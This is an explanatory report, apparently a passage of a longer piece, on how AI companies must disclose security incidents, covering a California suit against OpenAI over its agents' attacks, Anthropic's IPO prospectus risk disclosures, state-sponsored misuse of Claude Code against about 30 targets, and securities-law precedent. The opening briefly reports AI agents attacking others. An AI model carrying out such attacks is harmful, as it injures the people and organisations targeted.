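California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026. CalMatters describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company responsible for its agents' attacks. The case could reveal documents that SB 53 never required OpenAI to submit.

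### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. It published the full document on October 26, the day the Washington Post reported the Cathedral intrusion. Once its registration takes effect, Anthropic will have to follow the SEC's incident rule, and the law will for the first time require a theft of research to be reported if it is material.

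CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of hackers, government-backed attackers and insiders, including people who might get a job under a false identity. Companies list such dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how often they have occurred.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing describes a September 2025 case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to try to infiltrate about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. This was misuse of Anthropic's product, not a break-in at the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* says the filing also cites "the recent cybersecurity incidents" as an example of what autonomous AI can do. No press account says the filing names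 Cathedral.

A warning about what hackers "could" do may mislead investors if hackers have already done it. Alphabet faced a lawsuit after it found a flaw that had exposed Google+ users' data and told investors in 2018 that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the main claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. Anthropic could argue that Cathedral was a bounty researcher and that the intrusion was too limited to matter to investors. It can also amend the prospectus before selling any shares.

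OpenAI's first Mixpanel statement wrongly ruled out any effect on ChatGPT users. If a listed company made an important error of that kind, its shareholders could sue.

Disclosure to investors is an imperfect substitute for disclosure to the public, though. According to CBS News, Anthropic is expected to be valued at more than $1 trillion, so a secret worth $1 billion to a rival would be less than 0.1% of the company's value. Materiality doesn't depend only on percentages, but a larger company can more easily decide that a given theft is immaterial, even if a foreign government gains just as much from it.
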